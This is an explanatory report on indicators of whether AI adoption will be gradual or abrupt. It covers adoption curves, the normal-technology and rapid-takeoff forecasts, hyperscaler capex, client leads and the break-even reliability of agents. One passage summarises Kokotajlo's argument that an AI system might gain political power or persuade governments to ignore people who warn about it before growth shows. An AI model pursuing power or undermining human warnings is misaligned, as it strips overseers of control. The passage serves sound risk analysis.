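# Tracking whether AI adoption is gradual or abrupt: agent reliability, hyperscaler capital spending and client leads

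## What gradual and abrupt change would look like

Some forecasters expect AI to take decades to change paid work, as electricity did. Others expect most of the change within a few years, because they think AI systems will soon do the research that produces better AI systems. Change counts as gradual if AI takes over work slowly, across many years, so that people can observe the early stages before most of the effect arrives. It counts as abrupt if most of the effect, on one kind of work or on the whole economy, arrives too quickly for ordinary adjustments such as retraining or rewriting a law.

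A student starting a degree or a firm signing a ten-year lease has to commit before anyone knows whether AI adoption will be gradual or abrupt. Outsiders can get three kinds of early evidence. One concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent's success rate is the share of attempts at a task that it completes correctly. Its time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a statistical fit predicts a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

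Another kind of evidence is capital spending, or capex, by hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft). Capex is money put into long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The last kind is client leads, the enquiries that potential customers send to a firm or freelancer. Leads matter here when the seller offers work that AI could do, or helps others adopt AI. A lead is qualified once the seller judges that the work, the budget and the buyer are real.

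### Capability, use and effect

Talk of "AI progress" conflates what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, and how that use affects jobs and output, which can change at very different speeds. Mint's opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts claiming solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics with the columnist's bank, which still has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a funds transfer. One bank is weak evidence, but others have noticed the same gap. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are.

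Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, divide the process that leads from AI capability to effect into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review of their work in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, gives an example in which building the next language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. Slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with an AI code editor, and later adaptation.

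Employment can change before AI use does, though. An employer who expects AI to do junior work next year may stop hiring juniors now.

Economists call an indicator leading if it moves before the change it tracks, coincident if it moves at the same time, and lagging if it moves afterwards. The label depends on the change in question. The share of firms using AI is a coincident indicator of use but may be a leading indicator of employment. Agent success rates and capital spending both lead use, because a firm needs agents that work and enough computing capacity to run them. Client leads move a little later, but enquiries for translation, say, should still fall before translators' incomes do. Employment and productivity statistics usually lag. Earlier indicators give more warning but are less reliable, because much can go wrong between the signal and the effect. For example, an agent may excel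 at tasks that no firm needs done, or a data centre may stand half empty.

### Measuring the speed

The speed of AI adoption is separate from the shape of its curve. AI use could rise smoothly from almost nothing to almost everything in two years, or it could take twenty years with a sudden jump in the middle. The smooth two-year rise would still be abrupt for someone who needs four years to retrain, even though people tend to take "abrupt" to mean a sudden break.

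A usable measure of speed is the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Suppose that use follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that researchers often fit to the spread of a new technology. Write A for the share of firms or workers using AI at time t, K for the ceiling that this share approaches, t₀ for the moment it passes half the ceiling, and r for the growth rate:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

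Rearranging gives

ln( A / (K − A) ) = r(t − t₀)

so the left-hand side rises by r every year. When A is at 10% of the ceiling, A/(K − A) equals 1/9, and at 90% it equals 9. The logarithm has to climb from −ln 9 to ln 9, a distance of 2 ln 9, or ln 81, which is about 4.39. The time from 10% to 90% is therefore

T = ln(81) / r

T is 8.8 years when r is 0.5 a year and 2.2 years when r is 2 a year. The faster curve has the same shape as the slower one, compressed into a quarter of the time.

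| Growth rate r (per year) | Yearly growth at the start | Doubling time at the start | Time from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.2 | 3.5 years | 22 years |
| 0.5 | × 1.6 | 17 months | 8.8 years |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 8 months | 4.4 years |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 4 months | 2.2 years |

A shortcut follows from the formula: T is about 6.3 times the early doubling time.

Change is abrupt for a planner when T is shorter than the time they need to adjust, so no single value of r separates gradual from abrupt for everybody. Someone who needs four years to adjust faces abrupt change once r exceeds ln(81)/4, or about 1.1 a year, while a firm that can reorganise in one year could keep up with the same curve. The formula also applies to effects, such as the share of a profession's tasks that AI has taken over, if they also follow an S-curve. Their T may be much longer than the T for use.

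Early data are good for estimating r but poor for almost everything else. Far below the ceiling, K, the logistic curve is nearly indistinguishable from exponential growth, so K is hard to estimate. In an invented example with two kinds of work, 1% of firms use AI today and r is 0.5 a year for both, but the ceiling is 20% of firms for one and 80% for the other. After two years, 2.5% of firms use AI for the first and 2.7% for the second, a difference that most surveys would miss. After ten years, the figures are 18% and 52%.

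The ceiling lowers the observed growth rate, r(1 − A/K), as use rises. But when use is at a tenth of the ceiling, the rate has fallen by only a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45 in this example, and ordinary survey noise can hide a drop that small.

Early data also cannot rule out a later jump. The logistic curve has a fixed r and a fixed K, but in reality both can change. A much more reliable agent could raise both in a single year, and a court ruling on liability could lower them. An estimate of T from the first few years therefore assumes that whatever drove adoption in those years will continue, which the forecasters dispute.

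### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the slow view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so their claim allows for enormous effects. But they estimate that the economic and social impacts will be "slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. They do not express this as a growth rate. Reading it as twenty years from 10% to 90% gives an r of about 0.22 a year.

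Their reason is that several steps slow the economic impact of a new capability. In an essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) list building products, changing how organisations work and getting through regulation. They conclude that rapid and widespread job loss of the kind Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned about is unlikely. The essay also recounts the evidence that persuaded the journalist Derek Thompson of this: average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable.

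That evidence is weaker than it looks, because at 3% of the ceiling neither a fast adoption curve nor a slow one would show up in national statistics. The figures are evidence against predictions that mass displacement would already have happened, but they are little help in predicting what will happen by 2029.

The current version of the thesis dates from November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the bottleneck is the speed of human and organisational change. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want to know whether testing could go faster too, so they do not treat the delays as fixed.

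AI has improved fast on tasks where success is easy to verify, but Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

The thesis that AI is a normal technology is mainly about diffusion, so a single model launch should be only weak evidence for or against it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) made this point to readers who had come to agree with the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them.

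Some AI enthusiasts also hold versions of this view. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) describes a compounding revolution that is less than five years old and could take a century. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that he expects fast technical progress but slower and messier diffusion than his industry assumes, according to Search Engine Journal's *MIT, Anthropic & OpenAI Sent The Same Warning*.

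### The case for rapid takeoff

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects the opposite. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. At the time, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but many readers missed that their medians were somewhat later.

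The argument is that AI companies will automate coding, then the rest of their research, and that each generation of systems will help produce the next one sooner. The group tracks this with two milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2026 Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median estimate for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

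In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028. Growth in this calculation is smooth, with a short doubling time and no jump.

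The result depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound. That figure is the bottom of the range in a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and using it in the same calculation gives spring 2030. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4, though he suspects that employees overestimate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) finds that events have moved at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the group's 2025 scenario. At 75%, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

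In November, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models themselves. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo responded by saying the "intelligence explosion", the runaway stage of AI improving AI, would come in 2027 after all. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks inside the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the finding. The finding also rests on well-specified tests, where Kapoor and colleagues would expect the fastest progress.

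Others have shifted in the same direction, though not quite as far. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster capability gains within a year or two. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and presents this as lower than the AI Futures Project's newest estimate.

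### What each side expects by 2030

Both sides expect AI capability to keep rising fast, though Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful about open-ended work. They disagree mainly about whether human and organisational bottlenecks would still slow the adoption of systems far more capable than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor think they largely would. Those who expect rapid change think progress will happen first inside AI companies, where few of those bottlenecks apply, and that by the time it reaches everyone else, the systems will be good enough to overcome them.

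People who hold the slow view expect no rapid and widespread job displacement in the next few years, whatever the models can do. Kokotajlo expects a wave of mass unemployment to begin between 2028 and 2030, after AI companies have automated their own research, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. The absence of mass unemployment in 2027 would therefore fit both views, but its absence in 2031 would count heavily against his, unless governments or companies had deliberately slowed AI development. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date after a deliberate slowdown would not count against them.

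Many people hold intermediate views. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation that Patel (2026) published in late November, Kokotajlo gave a probability of more than 50% to an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gave it about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

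## Choosing which indicators to follow

Employment figures for 2031 would do much to settle the disagreement, but they will come too late for someone choosing a degree in 2027. An indicator is worth following in the meantime if it moves early, the rival views predict different values for it, new readings appear often, it is hard to game, and people know how large its errors are.

### Tests for an indicator

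Economists have decades of experience with indicators that warn of recessions and recoveries. *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) describes how the OECD chooses series that turn before the economy does. The OECD aims for an average lead of six to nine months and checks how much the lead varies between turning points. It also requires an economic reason for the lead. New orders qualify because factories receive orders before they make the goods.

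A long lead is less useful if readings are infrequent or noisy. For example, a hypothetical quarterly series leads employment by nine months, is published after a one-month delay, and needs two readings to distinguish a change from noise. That leaves two months to act. A monthly series with the same lead and delay that needs three readings leaves five months.

The OECD can measure how far ahead its indicators turn because economies have been through many peaks and troughs. AI adoption has happened only once and is unfinished, so lead times for AI indicators are judgements about how long each step takes. Warning matters most if change is abrupt, but the steps may then be shorter than expected.

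Intelligence analysts use the word diagnosticity for how well a piece of evidence separates rival explanations. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a method devised by Heuer, they draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side to find the evidence that best tells the hypotheses apart. The method is meant to protect analysts from confirmation bias, according to Dhami (2019). The likelihood ratio measures diagnosticity as how many times more probable an observation is if one view is true than if its rival is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that low unemployment throughout 2027 has a probability of 95% on the gradual view and 85% on the abrupt one. The ratio is about 1.1, so the observation should barely change anyone's mind, however accurate the statistics are.

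AI developers can game a public benchmark by training a model towards it, and companies can announce spending that they never make. Figures that companies must report to a regulator are harder to manipulate. To limit errors, the OECD prefers series that statisticians rarely revise by much, and it checks whether a series has missed past turning points or signalled ones that never happened.

### Early signs that outsiders can see

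In early 2025, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman published *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which describes the slowest and fastest paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that he could defend and looks for observations that would distinguish them. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. In the slow scenario, AI is as embedded in daily life by 2035 as the smartphone, but the world overall is much the same. Even in the fast scenario, AGI before the end of 2028 would require several lucky breakthroughs.

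Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, but he doubted outsiders would be able to find out. METR's November report on Anthropic has since given them a partial answer.

His public list covers capability, use and inputs:

- **Capability:** reasoning models improve on problems without clear right answers as well as on mathematics and code. AI can work outside a chat window, for example by drafting a marketing campaign from a company's internal files. It makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick.
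- **Use:** many people trust agents with goals that take hours. They hand over longer and longer tasks and find the wait and the cost worthwhile. Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts who are willing to rearrange their work around the software.
- **Inputs:** a larger model is better at many things at once, spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically, and at least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models.

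Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025, and on almost all of them in 2026, if AGI were only a few years away.

The emphasis on messy work comes from the slow scenario, in which AI is good only at neatly defined problems. Such problems make up only part of most jobs, and the rest limits how much faster AI can make the worker. If AI did half of a job instantly, the worker would be only twice as fast. In a 2026 review of the evidence, the podcaster Wiblin counted the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

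Newman derived his indicators from two rival scenarios, so they distinguish well between the two, but most are hard to measure. Data-centre spending figures are published regularly, but whether a new model is impressive enough is partly a matter of taste. Adoption is ambiguous even by his own account. If regulation or entrenched interests hold it back, AGI could still be near, provided that AI development continues. If inertia is a major obstacle, that may mean AI is still too inflexible to fit into ordinary work, which would point to a slower path.

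### From capability to effect

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) arrange their indicators in the usual sequence for general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy as electricity did. Capabilities improve and costs fall first, then firms invest and adopt, and productivity and employment respond later.

The paper measures capability with METR's time horizons, because a high score on an exam-style benchmark does not mean that a system can complete tasks at work. It also tracks costs, since AI may be able to do a task but still be more expensive than a person. For costs, it uses the price of leading chips relative to their computing power and memory bandwidth. It also uses Korean export prices for memory chips, because two Korean firms supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, a standard type of computer memory.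 It leaves out what firms pay to use AI models, because large customers may not pay the list price, and a model that costs more per token, the unit of text by which providers charge, may need fewer tokens per task.

To track investment, they combine quarterly capital spending from company filings with monthly data on data-centre construction, quarterly investment in computers, and US chip production. Construction gives early notice because data centres are built before servers are installed, while investment in computers captures the equipment that makes up most of a data centre's value. Rising chip production would mean that supply is catching up with demand. They also estimate how much AI-related spending contributes to GDP growth after allowing for imports. A Census Bureau survey of firms, updated every two weeks, tracks adoption.

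The last stage covers productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI; unemployment and labour-force participation among young and prime-age workers; and layoffs and job openings. It includes breakdowns by exposure and age because effects on exposed industries and junior staff could appear well before national averages move.

In July 2026 Soto and colleagues judged that the evidence fitted a buildout phase rather than the start of broad displacement. They would treat any of three developments as a sign of a possible shift: a lasting change in the labour market for groups exposed to AI, capital spending accompanied by productivity gains, or a widening productivity gap between more and less exposed industries. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found sharply rising investment and fast-growing adoption, but small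 effects on jobs and productivity. They attribute the recent pickup in US productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

The sequence helps to show which stage the economy has reached, but gradual and abrupt change could both pass through the same stages at different speeds. Productivity gains in exposed industries one year after a jump in capital spending would favour abrupt change, while gains eight years after it would favour gradual change. Until the gains arrive, analysts can say only that the delay is longer than the time since spending jumped.

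### Direct measures of the economy

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab works mostly at the far end of that sequence. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) introduced the Takeoff Tracker in June, with takeoff meaning explosive economic growth driven by AI. The lab has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) favors direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators" because, if AI is transforming growth and productivity, the effects should eventually appear in the direct measures.

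| Series | Why it should rise in a takeoff | Evidence, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Labour no longer limits production | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | The same labour and capital produce more | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Output rises while hours worked do not | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | People who expect to be richer save less, and capital earns more | Mild |
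| Capital's share of income | Machines replace labour | Strong |
| Capital's share along the supply chain for electronics | Machines increasingly make machines | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Machines increasingly make machines | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Growth depends on chips and computers | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Software matters more than other intellectual property | Mild |
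| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Intellectual property matters more than other assets | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | More machines need more energy | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Computing in particular needs electricity | Mild |

The lab started from six indicators that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021. It kept productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped two others as too hard to measure: how easily capital can replace labour, and productivity growth that the national accounts miss. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because the ratio might rise while firms install machines ahead of demand, then fall once each machine produces more.

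To rate a series, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates how the series might have varied since then if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It then compares the latest year's average with those simulations. An average at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence, at or above the 95th as strong evidence, and at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence.

Under these rules, if every trend had gone flat in 2010, a fifth of the series, or 2.4 out of 12, would be expected to show at least mild evidence by chance. In July, six did, up from five in the first release, after the Stanford Digital Economy Lab moved real interest rates from neutral to mild. But the excess is not good evidence about AI, because the rules are designed to credit a trend that simply continues. Both strong ratings come from series that were rising long before ChatGPT. Averaging over a year also delays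 the signal, since three months after a sudden jump the average reflects only a quarter of it.

### Whether output moves too late

Kokotajlo argued against using GDP as a guide some years before his 2025 scenario. He was writing about catastrophic risk, so he cared about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different capabilities and follow after different delays. Raising world output means designing and testing products, building factories and displacing established competitors, which could take years. An AI system might need less time to gain political power, or to persuade a government to ignore people who warn about it. Countries might also hoard their best AI, so that it adds little to output.

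Kokotajlo's historical comparison is European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. One reader objected that European growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that GDP in the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world GDP, but maintained that dramatic events could still come first. He claimed only that the timing of output growth is loosely connected to the date that matters, not that output must move late.

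Workers and firms that follow only national growth figures could miss an abrupt change in one occupation. If an occupation earns 1% of national income and AI halves the labour it needs within a year, the saving is 0.5% of national income, which is easy to miss among the usual ups and downs of growth. Yet up to half of the people in that occupation may need other work.

Stanford's reason for using economic measures still holds, because they help show whether a transformation has occurred. Impressive agents and enormous data centres could both exist without much effect on growth, and economic measures guard against that false alarm. But they are a poor basis for decisions that people must make before the transformation. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released its first results, its own director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on lagging indicators.

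Some economic measures move early because they depend on expectations. Real interest rates could rise before output does, and Kokotajlo considered the share prices of AI companies a significantly better guide than world GDP, though still not a great one. Mukherjee's *The AI productivity boom has begun* describes a study based on share prices by Blumenfeld, Hazell and two other economists. They examined how closely firms' returns followed an AI index and how this varied with spending on programmers' pay, leaving out software companies and chip suppliers. They estimate that between November 2022 and December 2025 AI raised the market's valuation of software-engineering productivity by an amount equivalent to a permanent 32.6% increase in that productivity. This estimate reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

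### Timing capability itself

Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed counting the years between when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and when it could do all of them. This measures capability rather than output, so a task counts even if no firm has handed it over to AI.

The time depends on how much harder it is to automate everything than to automate a fifth, and on how fast AI improves in between. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute multiplies by g each year, the time in years is

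D = ln(10,000) / ln(g)

D is 5.7 years when g is 5 and two years when g is 100. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed the lower rate and could reach the higher one, partly because AI would be automating AI research by then. Overall, he estimated that if AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, takeoff has a 25% chance of taking under one year, a 50% chance of taking under three and an 80% chance of taking under ten. He stressed that these probabilities were not robust.

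He expected use to spread more slowly if the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. AI use would take roughly ten years to grow from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, because new technology takes time to install, workers and organisations would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over decisions. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, this corresponds to an r of about 0.43 a year. Someone with four years to retrain could therefore see AI's abilities change abruptly while the amount of work it does changes gradually.

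Nobody publishes the share of tasks that AI could automate, so Davidson's measure cannot be followed directly. Agents' success rates on tasks of known length are the nearest substitute.

### What reliability, capital spending and client leads add

An agent's reliability indicates what work people could delegate to it. If an agent succeeds only half the time, someone still has to check everything it does. Both the gradual and abrupt views of adoption predict rising scores on well-specified tests, so dependable success on messy, open-ended work would be more informative.

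Capital spending reflects what informed firms expect. Hyperscalers can see how much their customers use AI, and some develop leading models themselves. Newman included data-centre spending partly as a sign of the large companies' confidence. Their spending is more credible than a forecast because they lose money if they are wrong, but they can still overbuild. Soto and colleagues also caution that the totals include spending unrelated to AI and increasingly miss leased capacity.

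Client leads show what buyers do. They resemble new orders, which Gyomai and Guidetti class as an early-stage indicator. If most firms that ask for help with AI are about to adopt it, their enquiries should initially grow at about the same rate, r, as adoption. If enquiries doubled every 17 months, that would suggest an r of 0.5 a year; if they doubled every four months, it would suggest an r of 2. Most sellers can count only their own enquiries, so their data cover only part of the market.

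The lead times below are rough judgements of how far each signal moves ahead of widespread change in the work concerned.

| Signal | Expected lead time | New readings | Would favour gradual change | Would favour abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reliability | One to three years, or months if firms adopt quickly | Irregular, mostly after new models come out | Agents improve slowly when a high success rate is required, or improve mainly on well-specified tests | The length of task that agents complete dependably doubles every few months, including on messy work |
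| Hyperscaler capital spending | One to two years | Quarterly | Growth slows because customers take years to fill new capacity | Spending keeps multiplying and customers fill new capacity as soon as it opens |
| Client leads | One to six months | Weekly or monthly, from a seller's own records | Qualified leads for work that AI could do fall by a few per cent a year, and leads for adoption help take 17 months or more to double | Qualified leads for work that AI could do halve within a year at several sellers, and leads for adoption help double every few months |

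## Working out how reliable an agent must be

Whether an agent is worth using depends on both how often it succeeds and what happens when it fails. An agent that succeeds at half of its coding tasks may still save a lot of work if automated tests catch every bad attempt within minutes. But if an agent with the same success rate pays refunds to airline passengers and nobody checks the results, its mistakes may cost more than it saves.

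An average success rate of 50% also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. If it always completes the same half of its tasks and fails the rest, a firm could learn which ones to give it. If it has an even chance on every task, the firm would have to check each result before relying on it.

### The break-even success rate

The break-even success rate is the rate above which an agent costs less than a person, counting checks and mistakes. Suppose that a person charges H for a task, an agent run costs a, checking the result costs c, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the check catches every failure and a person then redoes the task, using the agent costs, on average,

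a + c + (1 − p)H

This is less than H when

p > (a + c) / H

In a hypothetical example, a person costs $100 per task, an agent run costs $5 and checking the result costs $15. Using the agent saves money if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. At a 50% success rate, the average cost per task falls to $70, even though a person has to redo half the tasks.

Without a check, nobody catches the failures in time. Write M for everything a mistake then costs, including putting it right. The average cost becomes a + (1 − p)M, and the agent pays when

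p > 1 − (H − a) / M

With the same $100 person and $5 run, the break-even rate is 90.5% if a mistake costs $1,000 and 99.05% if it costs $10,000.

| Success rate | Average cost, every result checked | Average cost, unchecked, $1,000 mistakes | Average cost, unchecked, $10,000 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 | $805 | $8,005 |
| 50% | $70 | $505 | $5,005 |
| 90% | $30 | $105 | $1,005 |
| 99% | $21 | $15 | $105 |
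| 99.9% | $20 | $6 | $15 |

The threshold therefore depends mostly on how cheaply someone can check the work. The same agent doing the same $100 task must be at least 20% reliable in one firm and 99.05% in another. Some work takes nearly as long to check as to do, such as a legal opinion that a second lawyer must research again. If the check cost $90 instead of $15, the threshold with checking would be 95%.

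Real checks also miss some failures. If the $15 check catches nine failures in ten and each missed failure costs $1,000, the reliability threshold rises from 20% to 58%. If each missed failure costs $10,000, it rises to 93%, so a check that misses even a small share of failures loses most of its value when mistakes are expensive.

The example has so far ignored human mistakes. If the person also makes the $1,000 mistake 2% of the time, and nobody checks their work either, the real cost of human work is $120. The unchecked agent then needs to be only 88.5% reliable.

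Once an agent succeeds often enough, checking its work costs more than it saves. If each mistake costs $1,000 and a $15 check catches every one, a firm saves money by dropping the check once the agent succeeds more than 98.3% of the time. If each mistake costs $10,000, the threshold is 99.85%. An agent can therefore be worth using with checks well before it is reliable enough to use without them.

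### Why long tasks need very reliable steps

Most tasks worth delegating take many steps, and the chance of failure grows with each one. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability s, the task succeeds with probability sⁿ. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets 95% of its steps right and so completes only about 36% of 20-step tasks. The agent would need to get about 99.5% of steps right to complete 90% of those tasks, and about 99.95% to reach the 99.05% threshold for unchecked work where a mistake costs $10,000.

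Error recovery greatly changes these figures. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, a 5% failure rate per step falls to 0.5%, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 90%.

People can correct the agent's mistakes instead. Suppose the agent gets 95% of its steps right on the $100 task and corrects none of its mistakes. With one $15 check at the end, a person has to redo 64% of the tasks, and the average cost is $84. If the person splits the same $15 into four shorter checks, one after every five steps, and redoes only the stretches that failed, about 23% of the work has to be redone and the average cost falls to $43.

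The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are. Alenezi calls sⁿ an upper bound because errors can cascade. This holds if the 95% comes from testing steps in isolation and small flaws early in a real task make later steps harder. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) offers some support, reporting that over 23,392 attempts, reliability fell more than proportionally as task complexity rose. Its measure of complexity combines a task's length with the type of work, so the result does not isolate the effect of length.

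But errors can also cluster on particular tasks, and then sⁿ is too low an estimate of how many tasks the agent completes. Suppose an agent never errs on 80% of tasks and gets only 75% of steps right on the others. It still gets 95% of steps right on average, but it completes 80% of 20-step tasks rather than the 36% that sⁿ gives.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) provides evidence of such clustering. Agent S3, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% on all ten attempts, and it never solved about 22%. If every task were equally hard, the 36% figure would imply a success rate of about 90% per attempt, and the agent would almost never fail a task ten times in a row.

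This matters for a firm that wants to rerun the agent after a failure instead of calling in a person. If attempts are independent and the check is perfect, the firm needs 1/p attempts on average, at $20 each in the earlier example. An agent that succeeds half the time then costs $40 a task instead of $70. But reruns are wasted on tasks that the agent never solves.

Clustering also makes it harder to show that an agent is above a high threshold. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that a 99.9% score still means 1,000 failures per million queries. They tested several models on grade-school maths problems generated from templates and found that failures were systematic rather than random. Concentrating on the kinds of problem that tended to cause failures took up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling.

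A firm that tests an agent on a random sample of its own tasks needs about 30 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent succeeds on more than 90.5% of them. To be equally confident that it succeeds on more than 99.05%, the firm needs about 314 such runs. These results apply only while the tasks stay the same, because the agent may fail on a new type of customer request.

### Whether reliability improves along with capability

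The fullest attempt to measure reliability separately from average success comes from a Princeton group that includes Kapoor and Narayanan. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety, and divide them into twelve metrics. Each dimension affects a different part of the break-even calculation:

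- **Consistency** is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. It determines how much a past success reveals about the next attempt, and whether a rerun is likely to help.
- **Robustness** is whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that break. If it does not, its success rate at work will be lower than in testing.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that can flag its likely failures makes checking cheaper.
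- **Safety**, in the narrow sense used here, is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows. It determines the cost of a mistake.

Being able to predict an agent's failures can save a lot of money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds 90% of the time and all its failures fall among the fifth of results in which it is least confident. Checking only those results costs an average of $3 a task, compared with $15 for checking every result, so the total cost per task falls from $30 to $18.

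Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as web research and handling files. They also attempted 26 of the original 50 simulated airline customer-service requests in τ-bench. The other 24 were excluded because separate researchers had found errors in them.

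Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed names and data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model looked for rule violations and rated how serious they were.

They designed the metrics so that higher average success would not automatically raise them. For outcome consistency, they take the share q of repeated attempts at a task that succeed, and compute

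(2q − 1)²

An agent scores 1 for consistency on a task if it succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five. If it succeeds in three, it scores only 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters.

Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline requests and barely any on GAIA. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, and they break fewer rules. They also recover well from broken tools. But they still often fail tasks they have solved before, and on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at identifying their own wrong answers. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps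 because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

According to Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model succeeded at 62.8% of GAIA tasks, with a reliability score of 0.79, and at 79.5% of the airline requests, with a score of 0.89. The reliability scores are not success rates, so they aren't comparable with a break-even threshold such as 90.5%.

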